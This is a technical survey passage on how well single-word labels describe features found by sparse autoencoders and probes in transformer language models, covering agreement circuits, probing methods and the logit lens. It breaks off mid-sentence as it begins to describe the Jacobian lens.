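# How well word-level labels describe what transformer features encode

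## What a feature is, what a label is, and what one word can leave out

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by taking its internal states apart. For language models, a common method is to split each internal state into a sum of components, called features, and give each feature a short human-readable label. People use the labels to search for features, compare them, or choose one to switch off. A large model's feature dictionary can have millions of entries, so the labels have to be short, and many are a single word or a phrase about a word. How accurate such a short label can be depends on what the feature encodes. Some features track a word, while others may track the sense in which a text uses the word, its place in the sentence, or its link to another word some distance away.

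### How the vector above a word comes to hold more than the word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or pieces of less common ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe this process in Pythia-70m, a small open model whose internals researchers often study. Its vocabulary of 50,304 tokens includes "uphold", but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds". The model looks up a vector of 512 numbers, called an embedding, for each token. At this stage the vector depends only on the token, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money.

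The vector then passes through a stack of layers, six in Pythia-70m. Each layer has an attention part and a second part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part computes a new vector and adds it to what is already there. The running sum is the residual stream. Every token position has its own, and for position $j$ and layer $\ell$ it grows like this, with $O$ for what attention adds and $m$ for what the MLP adds:

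$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell}$$

The MLP works on one position at a time. Attention is the only place where information crosses from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and at every position a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights $a_{ji}$ that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

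$$o_j = \sum_{i \le j} a_{ji}\, v_i$$

In "We were sitting on the river bank", a high attention weight between "bank" and "river" copies information from "river" into the vector at "bank", where later layers can use it to distinguish the two senses of "bank". The weighted sum includes nothing from later words, so a vector can hold a prediction of those words but no information copied from them.

In Pythia-70m, a word label could in principle describe a feature without losing information in only one place, the output of the first MLP. That MLP receives no attention output, so what it adds depends only on the token. After that, two occurrences of the same word can have different vectors when the text before them differs.

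### Features and the sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in these vectors are poor units of analysis. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. On that view, the better unit is a feature, which is a direction in the space of activations together with a rule for how strongly the feature is active at each position.

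Dictionary learning is the search for a large set of such directions, chosen so that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that sits outside the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a sparse code $f(x)$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

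$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. Training chooses the matrix $W_e$, the biases $b_e$ and $b_d$, and the directions to minimise the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the total size of the code. The penalty pushes most code entries to zero. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

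Nothing in this objective refers to words, grammar or meaning. A feature comes out of training as a numbered entry, and a person or another model labels it afterwards. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, defines a feature as a numerical value and a concept as a characteristic expressed in natural language. It counts a feature as interpretable only if the feature's values follow the presence or absence of a single concept. Many features may not meet that standard. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that current labelling pipelines assume every feature has a semantic explanation and overlook roles that come from the training objective itself.

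### Four kinds of label

The simplest label for a feature is the word on which it fires. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports features that activate only on full stops, only on "the", or only on line breaks. Another feature fires mostly on apostrophes but skips some of them, and two other features also fire on apostrophes, in contexts such as "they'll" and "don't". Removing the first feature reduced the model's prediction of a following "s", as in "let's", more than any other prediction. The label "apostrophe" fits all three features but leaves out the neighbouring text that distinguishes them.

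A word label can also come from the output side. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, multiply a feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ with which the model scores candidate next tokens:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The feature most promotes the tokens with the highest scores in $w$, and these tokens can serve as the label or be used to write one. (The logit lens applies the same step to a whole residual-stream vector.) Other methods label the feature with the vocabulary word whose vector is nearest to it.

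The words a feature promotes need not resemble the words that activate it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, described 250 features of the model Gemma-2-2B in two ways, by what activates them and by what amplifying them does to the output. Both descriptions passed the paper's tests for 215 features, and in 70.7% of those the two meanings differed. One feature, for example, fires on "tourism" and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The percentage depends on how different two meanings must be to count as a shift. Liu and colleagues count a feature that fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as keeping its meaning, but count one that fires on legal citations and promotes "Code" and "statutes" as shifting it. A looser standard would give a lower figure, but the tourism feature would still count as shifted, because a correct one-word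 label for its inputs would differ from a correct one for its outputs.

Linguists' annotation categories, such as "plural noun" or "subject", supply a third kind of label. The researcher starts with annotated text and looks for features whose activity matches the annotations. (A probe, which is a small classifier, does something similar with the whole vector.) Solinsky and Pakhomov compared each feature's activations on singular and plural versions of the same prompts and kept the features whose activation ranges for the two versions overlapped little. A category label names only a class of words, which can be too coarse. Of the "plural" features they found in Pythia-70m's embeddings, one responds mainly to people ("men", "children", "babies") and another largely to inanimate objects ("lamps", "trucks", "cameras"). The method also can't find features for categories that nobody has annotated.

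The last kind of label is a written description. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages on which a feature fired and write a phrase about it, for example "legal terms and court case references". They then had a model predict the feature's activations on other text from the phrase alone, and scored the phrase by the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. A sentence can describe context, but only if its writer notices it; otherwise, a long description may convey no more than a word label would. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report that their human annotators, who were machine-learning researchers, often labelled features by theme ("text about politics") and overlooked syntax ("plural nouns"). Cunningham and colleagues note that models writing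 descriptions sometimes miss patterns that centre on the next or the previous token.

### "The keys to the cabinet are on the table"

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) illustrates subject-verb agreement with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb takes its number from "keys". The singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb but does not affect its number, and Linzen and colleagues call such a noun an attractor. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformer, to predict the verb's number. It made errors in 1% of cases or fewer when no noun came between subject and verb, and in 5% to 7% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor.

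After "cabinet" in the sentence, a transformer computes the next word only from the vector at "cabinet", so by the last layer that vector must contain whatever decides between "is" and "are". It may also contain several other things.

| Kind of information | What the vector at "cabinet" may hold | Does the label "cabinet" cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The word is "cabinet" | Yes |
| Word sense | A piece of furniture, as opposed to a group of ministers | No, the word is the same |
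| Positional | Fifth word of the sentence | No |
| Syntactic | A noun, the object of "to", the end of a phrase | Only that it is a noun |
| Relational | The subject is "keys", which is plural and still awaits its verb | No |
| Topical | Household things, locks and furniture | By suggestion at most |

These are candidates, and it takes experiments to find out whether a given model holds each of them at a given layer. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested the plural subject directly in Pythia-1b, a sixteen-layer model, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They ran the model on one sentence of a pair and replaced the output of a single attention head at the final word with that head's output from the other sentence. The logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong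 verb's averaged 3.48 before the swap and −1.25 after it, so the model now leaned towards the wrong verb. Swapping a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output had about the same effect as swapping the whole output. The final word was the same in both sentences of a pair, so a label that names the word leaves out the difference that decided the verb.

The head that does this is in the fourteenth layer, so in the middle layers of Pythia-1b a dictionary might find little trace of the plural subject at "cabinet", and a word label there would leave out less. The smaller Pythia-70m also brings in the subject's number in a late layer. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in the output of its fifth attention layer that is active on the last word before the verb. The model uses this feature to produce plural verbs only when other words separate the subject and verb. That last word is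 "cabinet" in one sentence and "park" in the next. Marks and colleagues traced a similar route in the same model, with features that detect the subject's number, features that detect the start of the intervening phrase, and features that promote a verb form.

Almost all the features for grammatical number that Solinsky and Pakhomov found respond to plurals, and in Pythia-1b the neurons that pass the number along respond about as weakly to singular subjects as to words that are not nouns, so singular seems to be the default. In "The key to the cabinet", the subject's number may therefore correspond to no active feature, and a list of labels for the active features would omit it however well each label was written.

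### Three meanings of "token-level" and "context-level"

Throughout this literature, the terms "token-level" and "context-level" describe explanations, tests and dictionaries, and they mean something different for each.

An explanation is token-level or context-level depending on what it mentions. "Fires on 'cabinet'" is token-level, because a reader can check it by looking only at the token on which the feature fires. "Fires on the last word between a plural subject and its verb" is context-level, because the reader has to look at other tokens too. "Fires on 'cabinet' in the sense of furniture" is also context-level, even though it names a single word, because the reader needs other tokens to tell which sense is meant.

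Tests of a feature's description can score individual tokens or whole passages. The correlation score of Cunningham and colleagues compares predicted and true activations token by token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead have a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. They take the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and the description passes if the first group's average is higher. This test doesn't check which token activated the feature, so "text about furniture" could pass for a feature that fires only on "cabinet". Of two other widely used scores, detection measures whether a description picks out the right passages, and fuzzing measures whether it picks out the right tokens.

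A dictionary of features is called token-level because of the unit it is trained on. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard SAE as taking the representation of one token as its input. Every feature it learns is token-level in this sense, including one that tracks a subject four words back. Such features can still represent context, because attention has already written context into the vector before the SAE receives it. Training on longer spans changes the unit but does not by itself guarantee that the right explanation of a feature will mention context.

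The agreement feature in Pythia-70m needs a context-level explanation, though it comes from a token-level dictionary and could be tested at either level. Whether a word label is adequate depends on the kind of explanation the feature needs. A high score on a passage-level test is only indirectly relevant, as is the dictionary's token-by-token training.

### What a good label would have to do

Bricken and colleagues say an interpretation should describe when a feature is active and explain how it affects later computation, and that the two accounts should fit together. The description should hold up on varied text, including text written to test it. The label "cabinet" meets neither requirement for the agreement feature. A reader relying on it would wrongly expect the feature to be active in "The key to the cabinet", where the subject is singular, and inactive in "The men in the park", where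 it is plural. The reader would also have no reason to expect "are" or "have" as the next word. A better label on both counts would be "last word before the verb of a plural subject; makes plural verb forms more likely".

A description that correctly says what activates a feature may not say how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave a judge model three sets of generated text, one of them produced while they amplified the feature, and asked which set matched the feature's description. For residual-stream features of Gemma-2, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time using descriptions written from activating passages, and 56.5% using descriptions written from the words the feature promotes. Guessing would give 33%.

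A label based only on what a feature does when forced on can also describe that effect correctly and still be wrong about when the feature normally fires. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they forced it on at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees". When the model ran normally, the feature's activity followed the grammatical number of the noun inside the clause, "dog", and the model did not use the feature to choose the main verb.

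## Probes trained on linguistic annotations

How much a word label leaves out depends on what the model's vectors encode, which researchers can study without first choosing any features. They take text in which linguists have marked some property, such as each word's part of speech, run it through the model, and train a probe to predict the property from the vectors at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed, so if the probe does well on new text, the vectors carry information correlated with the property. The founding studies used two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT. ELMo is a stack of LSTMs, and BERT is a transformer in which each position receives information from the words on both sides.

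### Probes on one token, and how to check them

The simplest probe is linear. From the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ it computes a probability for each tag $y$:

$$p(y \mid h_i) = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. Each row of $A$ is a direction in activation space, much like a feature's direction, but the annotations determine it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained such a probe on ELMo's first layer, and it predicted the correct part of speech, out of 45, for 97.2% of words.

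That figure is hard to interpret by itself. A probe could recognise each word from its vector and memorise the word's usual tag, in which case the high score would show little more than that the vector identifies the word. Hewitt and Liang therefore built control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. For the task of finding which word another word depends on, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

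| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency link | Bilinear (a matrix between two vectors) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency link | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the MLP were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the MLP learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity (the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags) to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real ones. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read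 from the first layer, which helps the probe there. If so, some of the apparent grammatical information in an early layer is word identity, which a word label already describes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike any real language task because they give each word a fixed random tag. "Love" would always get the same tag, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb, and the best a probe can do is memorise the tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the annotations to someone who has the vectors, which removes the need to tune the size of the probe. Researchers still use controls, but now design them around the specific shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for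 Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the real outcomes among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat it.

### Word identity and inflection from layer to layer

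*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The probes predicted each word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

Linear probes recovered the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy fell with depth. It dropped from 0.9 to 0.3 in the model DeBERTa-v3-Large and from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish, but only to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Russian. Probes with a hidden layer lost less accuracy, so some information about the lemma stays in the deep layers in a form that a linear probe can't recover. For inflection, linear accuracy stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in most of the languages, and between 0.85 and 0.92 in Turkish.

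Word identity may not decline steadily across layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a linear map at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models made for comparing texts to identify the exact token at a position from its vector. Accuracy was very high in the earliest layers and lowest across roughly the middle half of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the output. Both studies find the word harder to identify in the middle layers than at the start. They disagree about the later layers, possibly in part because an exact token is a different target from a lemma.

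A second experiment by Rizwan and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the middle layers replace words with meanings. They compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else, and checked whether the sentence and its paraphrase had the closest vectors of the three. Failures were most common at about the depth where the token was hardest to identify, and scores on several standard tests of meaning dipped there too. Shared wording still makes vectors more similar in the middle layers, even where the token is hard to identify with a linear probe.

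A word label is thus safest in the first layers and needs more checking in the middle ones. The inflection results are weaker evidence about labels than they seem, because inflection is mostly visible in the word itself. A reader who sees the label "keys" already knows that the word is plural, and the probes score above 0.9 in the first layers, where vectors hold little information from other words. Only tasks that involve other words can show that vectors hold something a word label can't express.

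### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, built a single probe for many such tasks. It takes the vectors inside one or two marked spans of a sentence, pools each span into one vector, joins the results, and passes them to a small MLP that scores the possible labels. For example, if "Atmosphere" and "fun" are marked in "Atmosphere is always fun", the correct label is "nominal subject". Other tasks involve identifying whether two phrases refer to the same person, or who did what to whom. The probe receives no other vectors, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors inside the spans.

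The most relevant baseline is the same probe on word embeddings that carry no context. Adding context improved results a great deal on the syntactic tasks and comparatively little on the semantic ones. The relevant information was not concentrated at the top of the network. A learned mixture of all the layers of BERT or GPT scored one to three points higher on average than the top layer joined to the embeddings, and Tenney and colleagues attribute the gain to the intermediate layers.

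### The structural probe

Edge probing tells the probe which two spans to consider. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, set a harder test: can one linear map recover the whole parse tree of a sentence? A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance $d(w_i, w_j)$ between two words is the number of links on the path between them. These distances determine the tree, apart from the direction of its links, since the linked words are the ones at distance 1. The probe is a matrix $B$, trained so that

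$$d(w_i, w_j) \approx \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

Training minimises the absolute difference between the predicted distance and the parse-tree distance, averaged over all pairs of words in a sentence. The matrix $B$ is necessary because the vectors also hold non-syntactic information, which $B$ can discard. The researcher recovers a tree by computing all the predicted distances and taking the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words at the smallest total distance.

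A small case shows how this works. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is at distance 1 from "was", and "store" is at distance 4 from "was". The path from "store" to "was" runs through "chef", so "store" and "chef" are at distance 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's vectors have three dimensions:

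$$h_{\text{chef}} = (0, 0, 0), \quad h_{\text{was}} = (1, 0, 3), \quad h_{\text{store}} = (0, \sqrt{3}, 3)$$

The squared distances between these vectors are 10 for "chef" and "was", 12 for "chef" and "store", and 4 for "store" and "was". The verb is therefore closest to "store", its neighbour in the text. If $B$ drops the third coordinate, the squared distances become 1, 3 and 4, the same as in the tree, and the spanning tree joins both "was" and "store" to "chef".

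Squaring the distances makes this possible. Because 1 + 3 = 4, the three points form a triangle with its right angle at "chef". In general, every link in a tree can have its own direction, at right angles to all the others. If the plain distances had to be 1, 3 and 4, the points would have to lie on a straight line, and no arrangement could fit a word linked to three others.

*Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) reports scores for Hewitt and Manning's probe on a standard collection of parsed English sentences. The probe recovered 82.5% of the links between words from the fifteenth of BERT-large's 24 layers, and 77.0% from ELMo. Hewitt and Manning found no such transformation for their baselines. A second version of the probe estimates a word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector. It identified the root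 of the sentence 90.1% of the time.

### The polar probe and its failures

Distance alone can't separate "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", since "cat" and "chases" are one link apart in both. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added the missing information by also using the direction of the difference $s_{ij} = h_i - h_j$. Their polar probe trains $B$ on the distance objective and on a second one, which makes the transformed differences for one type of dependency parallel and those for different types perpendicular. Averaging the transformed differences for each type $c$ gives a prototype $V_c$, and the predicted type is the one whose prototype lies closest to the same line:

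$$\hat{t}_{ij} = \arg\max_c \left|\cos(B s_{ij}, V_c)\right|$$

The sign of the cosine then says which of the two words depends on the other.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested how well direction separates the types by measuring how often two links of the same type were more alike than two links of different types. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the untransformed vectors 80%. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%, which is chance. The untransformed vectors probably scored 80% because nouns tend to cluster with nouns and verbs with verbs, so the classes of the two words partly reveal the relation. Recovering the right links with the right type and direction is much harder. On that task, BERT-large scored 70.2%, Llama-2-7b 62.9% and Mistral-7B 60.6%, each at its best layer, the sixteenth, which is halfway through the two larger models.

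Later tests have shown that these probes rely on how close words are in the text. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) generated 80,000 sentences, controlling the distance between subject and verb, the depth of nesting, and the nouns in between. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb ("The mouse quickly and silently moves"), a distance of three words cut accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to attach the verb to both nouns, and it made more mistakes when the nouns were both singular or both plural. The probes still did better than the untransformed vectors overall, but not for very deep structures.

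It isn't clear to what extent the models themselves make these errors. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, which biases the probe, and the model may also encode syntax in a way that no linear map can read. The choice of layer could also matter, since Pythia-1b, for instance, adds information about the subject's number only in its upper layers. A probe trained on a middle layer of a left-to-right model may therefore be tested on a link that the model hasn't yet computed.

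Parsing needs information about word position. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (Tatariya, Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2025) compares 21 small models, three in each of seven languages. In each language, one model had no information about position, one had each token's absolute position, and one had the distances between tokens. After further training on dependency parsing, the models without position information were drastically worse in every language, including those with flexible word order, such as Hungarian. The models with relative distances generally did best. Because the further training changed the models' weights, the experiment measures what a model can learn to do, whereas a probe measures what a fixed layer already holds. The experiment also covers only models that read in both directions. A left-to-right model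 gets some information about order because each token receives nothing from later ones.

### Relations of meaning

Words can also stand in relations that no sentence creates, as "robin" does to "bird". Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested six of these: the more general term, the more specific term, the whole, the part, the synonym and the antonym. They took the vectors $e_w$ and $e_v$ of two nouns from different sentences and scored each relation $r$ with a matrix of its own:

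$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v$$

No word from the training pairs appeared in the test pairs. This matters because overlap can greatly raise a probe's accuracy. In an earlier study that Cao and colleagues discuss, a probe for more general terms in BERT was right over 90% of the time when one word of the pair had appeared in training, and under 60% when neither had.

The results were weak compared with a control, the same probe trained on random vectors. The best F1 score for any of the six relations was 0.27 above the control, for wholes in LLaMA-3.1-8B. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.) For synonyms, no model scored more than 0.12 above it. Cao and colleagues then reversed each pair and checked whether the probe predicted the reverse relation, as it should when "robin, bird" becomes "bird, robin". On this test, no score was more than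 0.18 above the control.

One likely reason for the contrast with syntax is that attention could not connect these words. In a parsed sentence, the model can copy information from one word to the other before the probe reads either vector. When the words are in separate sentences, the probe has to infer the relation from what each vector encodes about its own word. In LLaMA, removing the word itself hurt the prediction of the more general term far more than removing the context did (0.17 against 0.06). The main results come from the final layer, so they are less direct evidence about the middle layers.

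### How much syntax an attention head could use

A probe may extract information that no part of the model is able to extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, dealt with this by giving their probe the exact form of an attention head. It has a query matrix and a key matrix, trained from scratch, which produce a weight $w_{ij}$ for each pair of words. The probability of a tree $a$ is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees:

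$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j) \in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j) \in a'} w_{ij}}$$

Here $r$ stands for the sentence's vectors. The result, in bits, is the uncertainty about the tree without the vectors minus the uncertainty that remains when the best probe of this form uses them.

An English sentence in the data carries about 31.2 bits of information about its tree, equivalent to a choice among 2.5 billion equally likely trees. The attentional probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's seventh layer, leaving about as much uncertainty as a choice among nine trees. It extracted 25.5 bits from layer nine of RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. A version of the probe with identical query and key matrices, which resembles the structural probe, recovered only 23 bits, so the earlier probes probably underestimated the information available to attention. An untrained model gave no comparable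 result.

Pimentel and colleagues then extracted trees from the attention weights that BERT's own heads compute. No head produced anything close to a parse tree. Each head may use part of the syntax, or the heads may use little of it, and the probe doesn't show which.

Probes can likewise detect inflection accurately without showing that the model uses it. The later version of *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also reports attempts to steer models by adding vectors to their activations. In some models, the middle layers' activations occupy very few dimensions, and steering worked less well in those layers even though probes stayed accurate. A probe finds a statistical association between vectors and annotations, but the model's later layers may never use the direction that the probe relies on. Showing that they do requires an intervention, such as the swap in Pythia-1b that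 shifted the model towards the wrong verb.

### SAE features as inputs to a probe

All these probes take the whole vector as input, while labels describe single features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on the whole vector. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The tasks ranged from grammaticality and logical entailment to whether a headline had made the front page. For each task, they ran the vector at the last token through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and trained a linear probe on those features. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the original vector.

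They then imitated a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on validation data. When SAE probes were among the options, this procedure selected them in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. The SAE probes gave no average gain when training examples were few, when one answer was rare, or when some training labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary linear probes when the test text differed in kind from the training text, for example in another language. These dictionaries therefore gave the probes no useful advantage, even though each feature is supposed to stand for one concept. The results do not mean that the features' labels are wrong.

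Probes on more features did better, which suggests that many of the properties are spread over several features. Kantamneni and colleagues examined this in three tasks by having a language model rank the top eight features by the relevance of their written descriptions. For detecting the phrase "living room", the feature described as "mentions of living rooms" ranked first, and the probe worked better on unfamiliar text when it used only that feature. For deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that all eight features were necessary; if so, no single feature's label would describe what the probe detected.

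### One position, one end of a relation

For syntax there is a further difficulty, which a better dictionary of single-token features would not remove. The structural and polar probes work on the difference between two vectors, and because $B$ is linear,

$$B(h_i - h_j) = B h_i - B h_j$$

Adding the same vector to every word in the sentence changes neither the distances nor the directions between words, so the relation depends on both words' vectors. In the worked example, $B$ puts "was" at (1, 0) and "chef" at (0, 0), one link apart. Moving "chef" to (1, 2) would leave the vector at "was" unchanged but raise the predicted distance to 4.

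A feature is active at one position, and its label describes what is true there. The label can therefore describe one end of a syntactic relation, for example that the word is a subject or is deep inside a clause. Attention may also have copied a property of the other word to that position, as with the agreement feature in Pythia-70m. Even a good description of that feature can't identify which word is the subject, because the feature is active in the same way whether the subject is "keys" or "men". In a sentence with several plural nouns, the reader would have to work out from the text which one is the subject.

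## Naming a feature by a vocabulary word

The strictest word labels require no text, because a model's weights already contain vectors for words. Probes, by contrast, require annotated text, and written descriptions require at least some passages. Each vocabulary item has an embedding, used when it occurs in the input, and a row in the unembedding matrix $W_U$, used to score it as the next token. Both vectors have the same dimension as a feature's direction in the residual stream, so anyone with the weights can search for the word whose vector best matches that direction. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same set of vectors for both purposes, while Llama-3.1-8B uses separate sets.

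### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. GPT-2 turns its last layer's vector into scores for the next token, and nostalgebraist applied the same step to the vector $h^{\ell}$ at each earlier layer $\ell$:

$$y^{\ell} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{\ell})$$

In the earliest layers, the top-scoring words were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and almost never resembled the input word. By the middle layers, they were often sensible guesses at the next token. But nostalgebraist warns that the logit lens shows only some of what the vectors contain.

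The output-side word label for a single feature $i$ comes from $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i)$, the same formula with the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ in place of the whole vector. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Query Lens* that a feature's activation multiplies all the scores by the same number and so never changes their order. A feature therefore has the same word list in every text.

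In early layers, many of these lists are incoherent. For one feature in layer 1, Lee and colleagues found fragments such as "anwhile", "theless" and "aping". They attribute this partly to what the logit lens leaves out. When a feature adds its direction to the residual stream, the direction travels straight to the output, but every later attention part and MLP also receives it and changes what it adds in turn. For a small change, the total effect on the scores is

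$$\Delta y \approx W_U \Big[\prod_{k>\ell} (I + J_k)\Big] d_i$$

where $J_k$ describes how the output of part $k$ responds to its input, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the direct path. With only two parts left, the product is

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

The logit lens keeps only the identity term, $I$, and drops the others. After the first layer of GPT-2-small, a feature still has 22 attention and MLP sublayers ahead of it, so the product expands to about four million terms. Most of the dropped terms may be tiny, but the word list is reliable only if their sum is also small. The logit lens works best near the output because few terms remain there.

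### How many features have a coherent list

Liu and Deng counted the features whose top words belong together in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. A feature passed if its ten top words were similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few words. They applied this test to the logit-lens list and also to a list for the input side, which multiplies the feature's encoder direction $e_i$ by the embedding matrix $W_E$:

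$$l_i = W_E\, e_i$$

The highest scores in $l_i$ belong to the tokens whose embeddings would most strongly activate the feature.

On average, about a quarter of the features in each Gemma model passed on either side. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama, which has separate input and output vectors, input lists were mostly coherent only in the first third of the network, while the share of coherent output lists rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Around layer 11 of 32, the shares of coherent input and output lists were both below 1%.

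The percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. For the output lists of Gemma-2-9B, the average ranged from 50.5% under the most lenient setting to 10.0% under the strictest, although the pattern across layers barely changed. The spelling requirement also favours variants of one word ("http", "HTTP") over related words with different spellings, so the test probably rejects some useful lists. Liu and Deng used a language model to check whether the top five words shared a meaning, and its answers mostly matched the test results. They did not show the model the feature in use, so this agreement is evidence only that the lists are coherent.

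Liu and Deng tested whether the output lists matched the model's behaviour by removing individual features on the passages that activated them most. Removing a feature that had passed changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on model and layer. Both extremes came from Gemma-2-9B, the lowest at layer 20 and the highest at layer 40. Removing a comparison feature of similar size at the same position changed that word's score by about 0.1 or less. A coherent list is good evidence of what a feature promotes, though the comparison feature was a weak baseline because nothing linked it to the word.

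### The Jacobian lens

Incoherent lists in the middle layers could mean that the features have no word-like role, or that the logit lens is a poor way to read them. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, tests the second possibility by including the indirect effects. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer they measured how a small change in the vector at position $t$ alters the final-layer vector at that position and every later position $t'$, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

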